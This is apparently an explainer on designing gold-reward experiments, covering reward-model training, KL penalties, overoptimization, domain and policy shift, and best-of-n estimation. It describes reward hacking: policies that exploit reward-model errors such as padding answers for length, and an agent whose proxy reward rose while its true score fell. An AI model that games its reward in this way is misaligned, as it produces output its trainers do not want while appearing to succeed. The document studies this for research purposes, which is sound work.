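# Gold-Reward Experiments: Testing Whether a Reward Model Holds Up Under Optimization

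## Reward models, optimization and the two kinds of distribution shift

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, a reward model is trained on the comparisons, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the score only approximates human judgement, a language model trained for long enough can end up producing answers that score well but that people dislike.

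A gold-reward experiment measures when that happens. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of training costs too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated one fixed reward model as the ground truth and tracked its score while they optimized against a second model trained on its labels. The same test suits reward models that have to work where nobody has collected comparisons, for example in Korean when all the labels are in English. Engineers can adapt a reward model to such a domain, but they usually judge the result by how many preference pairs it ranks correctly, which doesn't show whether the gain lasts under optimization.

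### How preference pairs train a reward model

Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one that a labeller preferred and one that the labeller rejected. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from a language model that could already summarize Reddit posts and added a final layer that outputs a single number, and this is still the usual design.

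To turn choices between two responses into a training signal for one number, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_0$, given prompt $x$, depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

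Training then makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs.

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4, the difference of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.69 that a labeller would choose as this one did, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31, the loss would be 1.17, and the correction to the score difference would be a little more than twice as strong. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference. A reward of 1.2 therefore means little by itself, and researchers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the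 human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

A reward model gives each response a single number, which is a strong simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes it as especially crude when a task allows several valid tradeoffs, such as between concision and completeness. Two labellers who weigh brevity differently will contradict each other, and the reward model can only learn a compromise between their preferences.

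The standard check on the finished reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs that the model ranks the same way as the labels. Random guessing gives 50%. Human labellers often disagree with each other, so an accuracy between 60% and 80% can be respectable.

### Optimizing a policy against the score

The policy is the language model that writes the responses. The simplest optimization method is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, so all the optimization comes from selection. A larger n makes the selection stricter.

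Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely next time, over many rounds. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, and many later systems do the same:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

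Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_0$ is the policy it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\pi$ is much more likely than $\pi_0$ to write a given response, that response loses reward.

Averaged over the responses that the new policy writes, the logarithm in the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

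The divergence measures how far the optimized policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a policy has only two possible answers to a question, a short one it gives 80% of the time and a long one it gives 20% of the time. If training changes these shares to 30% and 70%, the divergence is $0.3\ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7\ln(0.7/0.2)$, or about 0.58 nats.

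Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters more here. The policy that maximizes penalized reward is the starting policy with each response reweighted exponentially by its score, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this form to describe how optimization shifts the distribution. With $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of reward makes a response about 7.4 times more likely relative to other responses, whether the point reflects real quality or a mistake in the reward model.

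### Overoptimization, with answer length as the example

Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward used to train the policy keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it using human judgments. They optimized policies to varying degrees against one reward model and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already reported the same divergence in an Atari experiment, where the true reward is the game score. When a new agent was trained from scratch against a frozen reward model, its reward under that model kept rising while its game score plummeted.

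Answer length is a simple example. Longer answers often contain more of what a reader needs, so length helps a reward model predict preferences on ordinary pairs. A policy optimized against that model can then raise its reward by padding its answers. Even a modest bias can be exploited. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also shortened the summary, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

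More recent training runs also show length bias. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. A variant that rescaled the reward to account for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra length did little or nothing to improve the answers. Chat quality also improved in the ordinary run, so the reward model was rewarding padding, but true quality had not yet fallen. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, offline evaluation and preventive fixes often failed to stop length bias from appearing once reinforcement learning began. The developers instead monitored for it during training and recalibrated the reward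 model when it appeared.

### Domain adaptation

All of this assumes labels for the prompts that matter. When those labels are missing, domain adaptation uses labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from a target domain to train a model that works on the target. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applies this setup to preferences, with human comparisons in the source domain and only prompts and unranked responses in the target. Two of its domain pairs are Reddit posts to news articles and engineering questions to cooking questions.

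A reward model sometimes works well on a new distribution without any adaptation. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was trained only on Reddit summaries, yet it agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news summaries, when labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%. But good results on the source dataset don't guarantee good results on others. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained strong reward models on labels from weaker ones and tested them on preference datasets that neither had seen. One model beat its weak teacher by 0.33 percentage points on the source dataset and by 4.69 on a second dataset, but fell 2.61 points below the teacher on a third. All three datasets were about helpfulness, and the team had designed the training method to preserve transfer.

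Most adaptation methods belong to one of three families.

Importance weighting weights each labelled source example by the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the source distribution, so a kind of prompt that is three times as common in the target counts three times as much. The weights can be very uneven, which makes the estimate noisy. *RLSbench* (2023) also cites findings that reweighting has little or no effect on very large networks trained for several passes over the data.

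Methods based on domain-invariant features train the network to represent source and target data similarly, in the hope that a scoring rule learned on one will work on the other. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a critic to tell the two domains apart and a language model to produce representations that the critic cannot distinguish. They note that the network may align the wrong features, in which case the representations would match but the preferences would not transfer.

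Pseudo-labelling means having a model label the target data and then training on those labels as if they were real. The labels are often wrong, which the survey *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) treats as the method's main weakness. Karouzos and colleagues used a variant in which a larger model writes a new answer to each target prompt, which then counts as the preferred answer. This substantially reduced the loss in quality from changing domain, but the resulting policies produced a much narrower range of outputs.

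### Domain shift and policy shift

Two distribution shifts, with different causes, occur when a reward model is trained on source labels and then used to optimize a policy in the target domain.

Domain shift is the change from source to target prompts, along with any change in language or style. It exists before anyone trains a policy, and optimization does not change its size.

Policy shift is the change in the responses as the optimizer updates the policy. It is zero at the start and grows with optimization pressure. It also depends on the reward model, because the policy moves towards responses that model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

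Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made nearly the same distinction, using the terms prompt shift and response shift, and tested each separately. To test prompt shift, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news. To test response shift, they kept the prompts and had a different language model write the responses.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put the distinction into a formula. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the distribution that supplied its training data. The gap between the reward it predicts for a policy and the true reward then satisfies

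$$\text{gap} \;\le\; C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{pol}} \times \varepsilon.$$

The coefficient $C_{\text{prompt}}$ depends only on how the prompts differ and equals 1 when they are the same. The coefficient $C_{\text{pol}}$ depends only on how far the policy has moved and equals 1 before optimization. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is 2 and $C_{\text{pol}}$ is 3, the gap can be as large as $0.05 \times 2 \times 3 = 0.30$. Fully correcting the domain shift lowers $C_{\text{prompt}}$ to 1 and the limit to 0.15, but $C_{\text{pol}}$ is still 3.

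That factor can become very large, because the definitions imply that $C_{\text{pol}}$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This lower bound is about 20 at a divergence of 6 nats, and Gao and colleagues went well beyond that level. At 6 nats, an error of 0.05 allows a gap of 1, the whole range of the reward, even with no domain shift. This is a worst case and real gaps may be far smaller, but a low error on the training distribution does not guarantee a small gap for a heavily optimized policy.

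Few experiments measure both shifts. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% with no translation, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. Unfamiliar responses therefore reduced this model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. However, the experiment used one small model, and translation doesn't select for responses that the reward model misjudges, as optimization tends to.

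Even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses would not remove policy shift, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model of limited capacity cannot match human judgement everywhere, so training finds the best fit for the responses in its data, which came from the starting policy. After the first update, the policy produces different responses, for which a different fit would generally be best. Their remedy is importance weighting, which weights each response by the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$.

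The same technique can therefore serve either purpose, but with different weights. Weights for domain shift compare how common a prompt is in the target and in the source. Weights for policy shift compare how likely a response is under the current policy and under the starting one, and they go out of date as training proceeds. A method can fully correct domain shift without reducing policy shift at all. Wu and Choudhury handle the two separately. For policy shift, they sample new responses after every round of PPO and adapt the reward model again.

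Adaptation could even add errors that an optimizer can exploit. If the larger model's answer is marked as better in every pseudo-labelled pair, a reward model may learn to recognize that model's style, and a policy can imitate the style without giving better answers.

In Wu and Choudhury's cross-lingual tests, adaptation raised average accuracy on target-language pairs from 62.1% to 66.1%. Those pairs came from a fixed dataset, and the responses had not been optimized. The tests therefore do not show whether a policy optimized against the adapted model also gets better.

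## Building the experiment: the gold model, its labels and the domain split

Testing whether optimization against an adapted reward model improves a policy requires true scores for new responses in a domain where nobody has collected comparisons. A gold reward model provides them because the experiment defines its scores as the truth. The experimenter can use it to label source pairs, withhold its labels on target pairs, and still score every response the optimized policy generates.

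### The original design

Gao and colleagues established the design that later experiments followed in 2022, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Their gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They also trained two smaller proxies, but dropped them because their accuracy was close to chance.

For each prompt, the starting policy wrote two responses, and the team marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% to measure the proxies' validation loss. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data didn't raise the gold score after optimization, but four times as much data did, so new comparisons are a better use of a limited budget than extra passes.

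Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable, because each model has its own zero point and spread. After the experiments, the team shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. They also rescaled each proxy's scores to correct its confidence.

The last adjustment compensates for the labels. Two gold scores that differ by 0.1 imply a preference probability of 52%, and two that differ by 3 imply 95%, yet both pairs get the same label. A proxy trained on such labels learns the wrong level of confidence. Let $\Delta g$ and $\Delta p$ be the gold and proxy score differences for a held-out pair, and let $q = \sigma(\Delta g)$ be the gold model's preference probability, or soft label. Recalibration picks the multiplier $c$ that minimizes

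$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\,q \log \sigma(c\,\Delta p) + (1-q)\log \sigma(-c\,\Delta p)\,\big].$$

After the proxy reward is multiplied by $c$, a proxy difference of 1 implies roughly the same preference probability as a gold difference of 1. If the plot shows gold reward in standard deviations, the recalibrated proxy reward needs to be divided by the same standard deviation so that both curves are in the same units.

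None of this affects best-of-n, because the order of the responses stays the same. The team expected almost no effect on reinforcement learning either, since the updates made by their optimizer, Adam, depend little on the scale of the loss. But nearly all their runs had no KL penalty. With a penalty of fixed strength $\beta$, doubling a proxy's scores halves the relative weight of the penalty, so the policy moves further from its starting point. Anyone who uses a penalty should therefore put the proxies on a common scale before training the policies.

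*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler normalization, giving every reward model a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one on the same pool of responses from unoptimized policies. This needs no soft labels, but it counts a proxy's noise as part of its spread. The proxies in the paper's reinforcement learning runs correlated with gold reward at about 0.71. If the scores were jointly normal, selecting responses one standard deviation higher on the proxy would raise gold reward by only 0.71 standard deviations, even if the proxy had no exploitable flaw. Recalibration largely removes this shortfall in advance, so the same run can show a wider gap between proxy and gold under the simpler normalization than under recalibration.

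### Choosing the gold model

The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with open models, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They argued that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and a gold model that the proxy cannot fully imitate reproduces that situation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

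If the gap between the proxy and the gold model is too small, there may be little to measure. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested three proxies against one gold model. Two used the same smaller network, which agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs as downloaded and 85.7% after training on gold labels. The third was larger and built on the same kind of network as the gold model. It agreed on 95.2% of pairs, and with it all the optimization methods gave similar gold curves. A pilot should check that the proxies make enough errors for a policy to exploit.

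A large gold model takes a lot of compute because it has to score every response in the evaluation. The test pool of Aouad and colleagues held 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, so a 70-billion-parameter model had to score more than a million responses. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A gold model of about 8 billion parameters with proxies of 1 to 2 billion is a reasonable compromise, and leaves more compute for prompts and repeat runs.

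Wang, Du and colleagues averaged two 8-billion-parameter gold models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1. Their scores correlated at 0.925, and they agreed on 91.4% of a set of calibration pairs. The Qwen-based model scored responses from the Qwen policy about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama-based one. Averaging halves a bias of this kind, and the team could also check each result under either gold model alone. However, both models come from the same Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so averaging won't remove mistakes they share. A single gold model needs less compute and gives the experiment a simpler definition of truth. A sensible compromise is to label with one model and keep the other to rescore the finished outputs.

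### Turning gold scores into labels

Deterministic labels always mark the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues also tried the alternative, drawing each label at random using the Bradley-Terry probability, but the results were noisier.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, Bradley-Terry sampling flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The team drew the labels once and kept them fixed. They used the same initial proxy weights, comparison order and evaluation responses as in the deterministic runs, so that any difference came from the label noise.

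The share of flipped labels depends on the scale of the gold scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the sampled labels less noisy, so a study that samples labels should report how many it flipped. Sampling also limits a proxy's measured accuracy. If a third of the labels are flipped, even a perfect proxy will match only about two thirds of them. Held-out accuracy should therefore be measured against the deterministic gold ranking, whatever labels the proxy trained on.

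Coste and colleagues instead flipped 25% of labels at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators. This noise affects obvious pairs as often as close ones. Bradley-Terry sampling mislabels about 5% of pairs whose gold scores differ by 3, and about 45% of pairs whose scores differ by 0.2. People probably also make more mistakes on close pairs, so Bradley-Terry sampling is the more natural choice for a noisy run. For comparing adaptation methods, deterministic labels are the better default, because the differences between proxies may be small and label noise would make them harder to detect. Repeating the comparison once with sampled labels can then show whether the ranking of the methods stays the same.

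Dropping close pairs also raises measured accuracy, because it removes the hardest cases. Wang, Du and colleagues dropped pairs whose gold scores differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations. In a domain test, the same cutoff could remove more pairs from one domain than from the other, and the filter would then cause part of the apparent accuracy gap between domains. Keeping all pairs except those with identical responses avoids this problem.

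### Accuracy matching, seeds and prompt sets

If one proxy has a better pressure curve than another and also a higher held-out accuracy, the better curve might simply reflect the higher accuracy. Accuracy matching tests this by weakening the more accurate proxy until the two are level. With 20,000 training pairs, the Qwen proxy of Wang, Du and colleagues reached 86.6% accuracy, against 79.7% for the Llama proxy and 78.6% for a proxy built on OLMo 2, a third open-model family. The team trained 12 more Qwen proxies on between 2,000 and 3,500 pairs and chose 3,000, which gave an average accuracy of 79.5%. For reinforcement learning, they picked a Qwen and a Llama proxy that both scored 79.8%. However, proxies matched this way are trained on different amounts of data, and they can make different mistakes even when their accuracy is equal.

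Results also vary by chance, and studies differ in which stages they repeat with each new seed. For their smallest summarization model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated everything from the starting policy onwards, so each of three seeds had its own preference dataset. Coste and colleagues changed only the output layer's initial weights and the order of the data between proxy seeds. An adaptation method acts during proxy training, so a test of adaptation has to repeat at least that stage. Training five policies against one adapted proxy would show how much policy training varies, but not whether the method would work a second time. With best-of-n, adding proxy seeds takes little compute, because every new proxy can score the same stored responses.

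Each stage needs its own prompts. Wang, Du and colleagues removed duplicates and split the rest into 20,000 prompts for reward modelling, 10,000 for reinforcement learning and 1,000 for evaluation. Aouad and colleagues chose their learning rate on 64 prompts that appeared in neither the training nor the test set. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, were less strict and used the same 1,000 pairs of stories to validate the gold model and the proxies, and took their policy validation prompts from those pairs too. None of the pairs were used to train the gold model, but any quirk of those prompts could affect all three measurements.

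### Splitting the domains

A test of adaptation adds a second domain, the target. The gold model labels the source pairs and can also label the target pairs, but the experimenter doesn't use the target labels to train the adapted proxy or show them to anyone choosing its settings.

The experimenter then trains three proxies from the same pretrained network. The source-only proxy trains on the labelled source pairs. The adapted proxy trains on the same pairs plus unlabelled prompts and responses from the target domain. The target-labelled proxy trains on gold labels for those same target responses. The experimenter optimizes policies against each proxy on target prompts and scores the results with the gold model.

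The source-only curve shows how the reward model performs without adaptation, and the target-labelled curve shows roughly how it would perform with target labels. The gap between them is the room for improvement. Sometimes there is hardly any, as when Stiennon and colleagues moved their reward model from Reddit posts to news, so it is worth measuring the accuracy gap before running any optimization.

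Accuracy matching is also useful here, because an adapted proxy may have a better curve than the source-only proxy only because it ranks more target pairs correctly. A fourth proxy, trained on just enough gold-labelled target pairs to match the adapted proxy's accuracy on the target, can test this. If the adapted proxy's gold reward peaks earlier or lower than the fourth proxy's, its accuracy held up less well under optimization than the same accuracy gained from labels. If the curves coincide, it held up equally well.

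Adaptation methods often change several things at once, so experiments on them need controls. When Ackermann and colleagues tested their importance weighting under an 8-billion-parameter gold model, they also changed the reference policy in the KL penalty and reset part of the training state, so they ran each of those changes separately with the original proxy. The weighting itself was very mild because they raised the weights to the power 0.001 to reduce variance, which turns a likelihood ratio of one million into 1.014. For domain adaptation, a good control is to run the whole method with unlabelled source text in place of the target text. Any improvement that remains comes from the extra training steps or regularization, not the target text.

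### A specification with numbers

The design below uses English as the source domain and German as the target. The policy and the proxies start from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the policy is first trained on demonstrations in both languages. The gold model is the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2, and the Qwen-based version is kept for rescoring. The starting policy generates all the responses in the proxies' training data, in both languages.

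| Prompt set | Domain | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Use of gold scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy training, labelled | English | 20,000 | 2 | Labels for the source-only and adapted proxies |
| Proxy validation | English | 1,000 | 2 | Choice of settings and checkpoints |
| Proxy training, unlabelled | German | 20,000 | 2 | Labels for the target-labelled proxy only |
| Accuracy test | German | 5,000 | 2 | Held-out accuracy, after all choices are final |
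| Calibration | German | 1,000 | 2 | Scale of the plots, after training |
| Policy training | German | 10,000 | Written during training | None |
| Optimization test | German | 1,000 | 256 | Pressure curves |

If the German prompts are translations, each original prompt should go into one set before anyone translates it. Otherwise a proxy may train on the English version of a German test question.

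Each proxy trains for one pass with the Bradley-Terry loss, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 64 pairs, the settings used by Wang, Du and colleagues. Aouad and colleagues chose the same learning rate after pilot runs. If the adaptation method needs more updates, the source-only proxy should get the same number. Five seeds for each of the three proxies make 15 training runs, and the control with English text adds five more.

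One can build the accuracy-matched proxy by training on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 labelled German pairs with three seeds each, using the results to find the size that matches the adapted proxy's accuracy, and then training five proxies at that size. The matching should use a separate part of the labelled German training pairs, so that the accuracy test set remains unused.

Two checks come before optimization. First, the two gold models should agree on German pairs about as often as on English ones, because otherwise the gold scores may be erratic in the target domain. Second, the target-labelled proxy should beat the source-only proxy by several percentage points of accuracy. With 5,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a three-point gap would be clear. If either check fails, switching to a different domain pair is more useful than adding runs.

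Best-of-n comes first, and all the proxies score the same 256,000 responses. Running the source-only proxy on 1,000 English test prompts is also useful, because that curve involves policy shift without domain shift. Comparing it with the German curve shows how much the domain shift adds.

The next step is reinforcement learning, with three seeds for each of the source-only, adapted, target-labelled and accuracy-matched proxies. Each seed uses a different trained proxy. Before these runs, each proxy's scores are divided by their standard deviation on the starting policy's German responses, which gives the KL penalty a similar strength in each run and needs no gold labels. The 12 comparable runs of Wang, Du and colleagues took 362 hours on A100 processors, their 39 proxies took 33 hours and their best-of-n scoring took 67. The whole design should take roughly 450 hours, plus whatever the adaptation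 method adds.

### Errors of construction and how they show

The easiest mistake is to train the adapted proxy without target labels but then keep the checkpoint or adaptation strength that does best on gold-labelled target pairs. Nobody could make that choice in a real unlabelled domain. Part of the resulting gain is also luck. On 500 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If 20 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would look about 3.6 points better than it is, which is nearly as large as the 4-point gain from adaptation in Wu and Choudhury's cross-lingual tests.

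Wang, Liu and Blanchet never used gold scores to update a policy, but they did use them to tune their method's settings. That may be acceptable in a comparison of optimization methods, but in an adaptation test it would undermine the premise that target labels are unavailable. Experimenters can detect this leak by choosing the checkpoint again with only source labels and unlabelled target text, then checking whether the method's advantage shrinks. Keeping a dated log helps to prevent the leak. Wang, Du and colleagues recorded every change to their plan and what data they had seen at the time. For example, they recorded that they had seen only accuracies when they matched the proxies.

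A less obvious leak occurs when the model that pseudo-labels the target pairs is closely related to the gold model, because its labels are then nearly gold labels. As a result, the adapted proxy will agree with the gold model much more often than with a second gold model from another family.

A related error is to use a gold model that shares the proxy's base model. Reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes, and when a policy exploits a shared mistake, proxy and gold scores rise together. The pressure curve then looks better than it should. In a domain test, the shared base may also help the source-only proxy agree with gold on the target, which leaves less room for adaptation to show a benefit. Raychev and colleagues built their gold model, proxies and policies from the Qwen3 family, which made sizes easy to compare but did not rule out this problem, and a limited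 check with a different judge was inconclusive. Rescoring the saved outputs with a reward model from another family can address this. If a gain mostly disappears under the second model, it probably came from the shared base. Wang, Du and colleagues also compared each proxy's correlation with their two gold models and found differences of at most 0.03.

Scores on different scales can create or hide a gap between proxy and gold. Wang, Liu and Blanchet set both scores to zero at the start of training but left each on its own scale. For PPO they reported a gold gain of 1.20, a proxy gain of 2.35 and a gap of −1.15. Halving all the proxy's scores would turn the gap into +0.03 without changing the order of any pair. It would not affect their comparison of gold gains between methods. A simple test is to double one model's scores and see whether the conclusion changes.

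With two domains, normalizing with statistics from the source domain can also distort the scale. A proxy centred on English responses may give German responses a higher or lower average, and its target curve will then start above or below zero. If gold scores vary less in German than in English, dividing by the English standard deviation will make every gain in German look too small. Taking the mean and standard deviation from the starting policy's responses to the German calibration prompts fixes both problems.

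## Applying optimization pressure and measuring it

With best-of-n, one stored pool of responses is enough to measure every value of n. Reinforcement learning takes much more compute, but it can move a policy much further from its starting point and teach it behaviour that selection would never find.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n has no training steps to count, so researchers usually convert n into a KL divergence. The derivation replaces each response with its rank $u$, the probability that a fresh response from the starting policy would score lower under the proxy. If ties are negligible, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for the starting policy. The best of n responses ranks below $u$ only if all n do, which happens with probability $u^n$. Its density is therefore $n u^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for the starting policy, and the divergence is

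$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the last integral equals $-1/n$.

| n | 4 | 16 | 256 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.64 | 1.84 | 4.55 | 5.91 | 10.00 |

Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.69 nats of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues went from 1,000 responses per prompt to 60,000, and these sixty times as many responses added only about 4 nats.

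Earlier work, including that of Coste and colleagues, treated the formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, because a real policy can write the same response more than once. For example, if a policy has two equally likely answers, best-of-n picks the better one with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, although the formula gives 4.55 for n = 256. Later work, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), uses the formula as a bound.

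The bound is tight when every response is improbable. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For n = 256 and a $\delta$ of one in ten million, that is 0.013 nats. Any particular answer of a few hundred words is usually far less likely than that, but the formula can be badly wrong for one-word answers or for a policy that nearly always repeats itself. For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses $\varepsilon$, the starting policy's probability of the selected response:

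$$d_n(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^n\left(\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n}\right) + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

The experimenter averages this over the selected responses. The result is never larger than the value given by the usual formula. The team conjectures that, on average, it is also never smaller than the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture.

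### Reusing one pool of responses for every n

Drawing fresh responses for each value of n would be wasteful. Instead, the experimenter draws N responses to each prompt, sorts them by proxy score from lowest to highest, and averages the winner's gold score over all possible subsets of size n. The response in position $i$ wins a subset when the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. Its weight and the resulting estimate are therefore

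$$P_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}, \qquad \hat{G}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i\, g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is its gold score. Every subset is itself a valid best-of-n draw, so the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose N = 4 and the responses, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, have gold scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. The proxy ranks the last response highest, although its gold score is low.

| n | Weights, from lowest to highest proxy score | Estimated gold reward |
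|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.200 |

Gold reward rises at n = 2 and then falls, because stricter selection keeps the overrated response more often.

The estimates become noisier as n approaches N. The top response always has weight n/N, so at n = N the estimate depends on a single response per prompt. With 256 responses per prompt and n = 64, the estimate is about as precise as an average of seven equally weighted responses. A precise value at n = 256 requires more than 256 responses per prompt or many prompts. The binomial coefficients overflow ordinary floating-point numbers once N passes about 1,000, so it is safer to compute their logarithms, as Wang, Du and colleagues did.

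In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a version that handles repeated responses. If $E$ of the N draws score at or below a given response and $L$ score strictly below it, all copies of that response together get the weight $\big[\binom{E}{n} - \binom{L}{n}\big]/\binom{N}{n}$. They also stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems, with correctness as the true reward. As n grew, the proxy score of the selected answer kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, so the proxy score alone would not have shown where to stop.

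### Exponential tilting

Best-of-n keeps one response and discards the rest. Exponential tilting keeps the whole pool but gives more weight to responses with high proxy scores. For a pool of $S$ responses with proxy scores $r_i$, the weights and the divergence from equal weighting are

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{S} e^{r_j/\beta}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \ln S + \sum_{i=1}^{S} w_i \ln w_i.$$

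The gold reward of the tilted policy is $\sum_i w_i g_i$. A smaller $\beta$ applies more pressure. If the four responses in the example above have proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the gold reward is 0.417 at $\beta = 2$, with a KL divergence of 0.14 nats, and 0.380 at $\beta = 1$, with a KL divergence of 0.44 nats.

These weights approximate the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Tilting therefore estimates, without training a policy, what reinforcement learning would achieve if it optimized its objective perfectly. The approximation worsens at high pressure, when a few responses have most of the weight. The divergence also cannot exceed $\ln S$, which is 9.0 nats for the pools of 8,192 responses that Aouad and colleagues used. In their experiments, peak gold reward grew similarly with the number of training comparisons under tilting and best-of-n.

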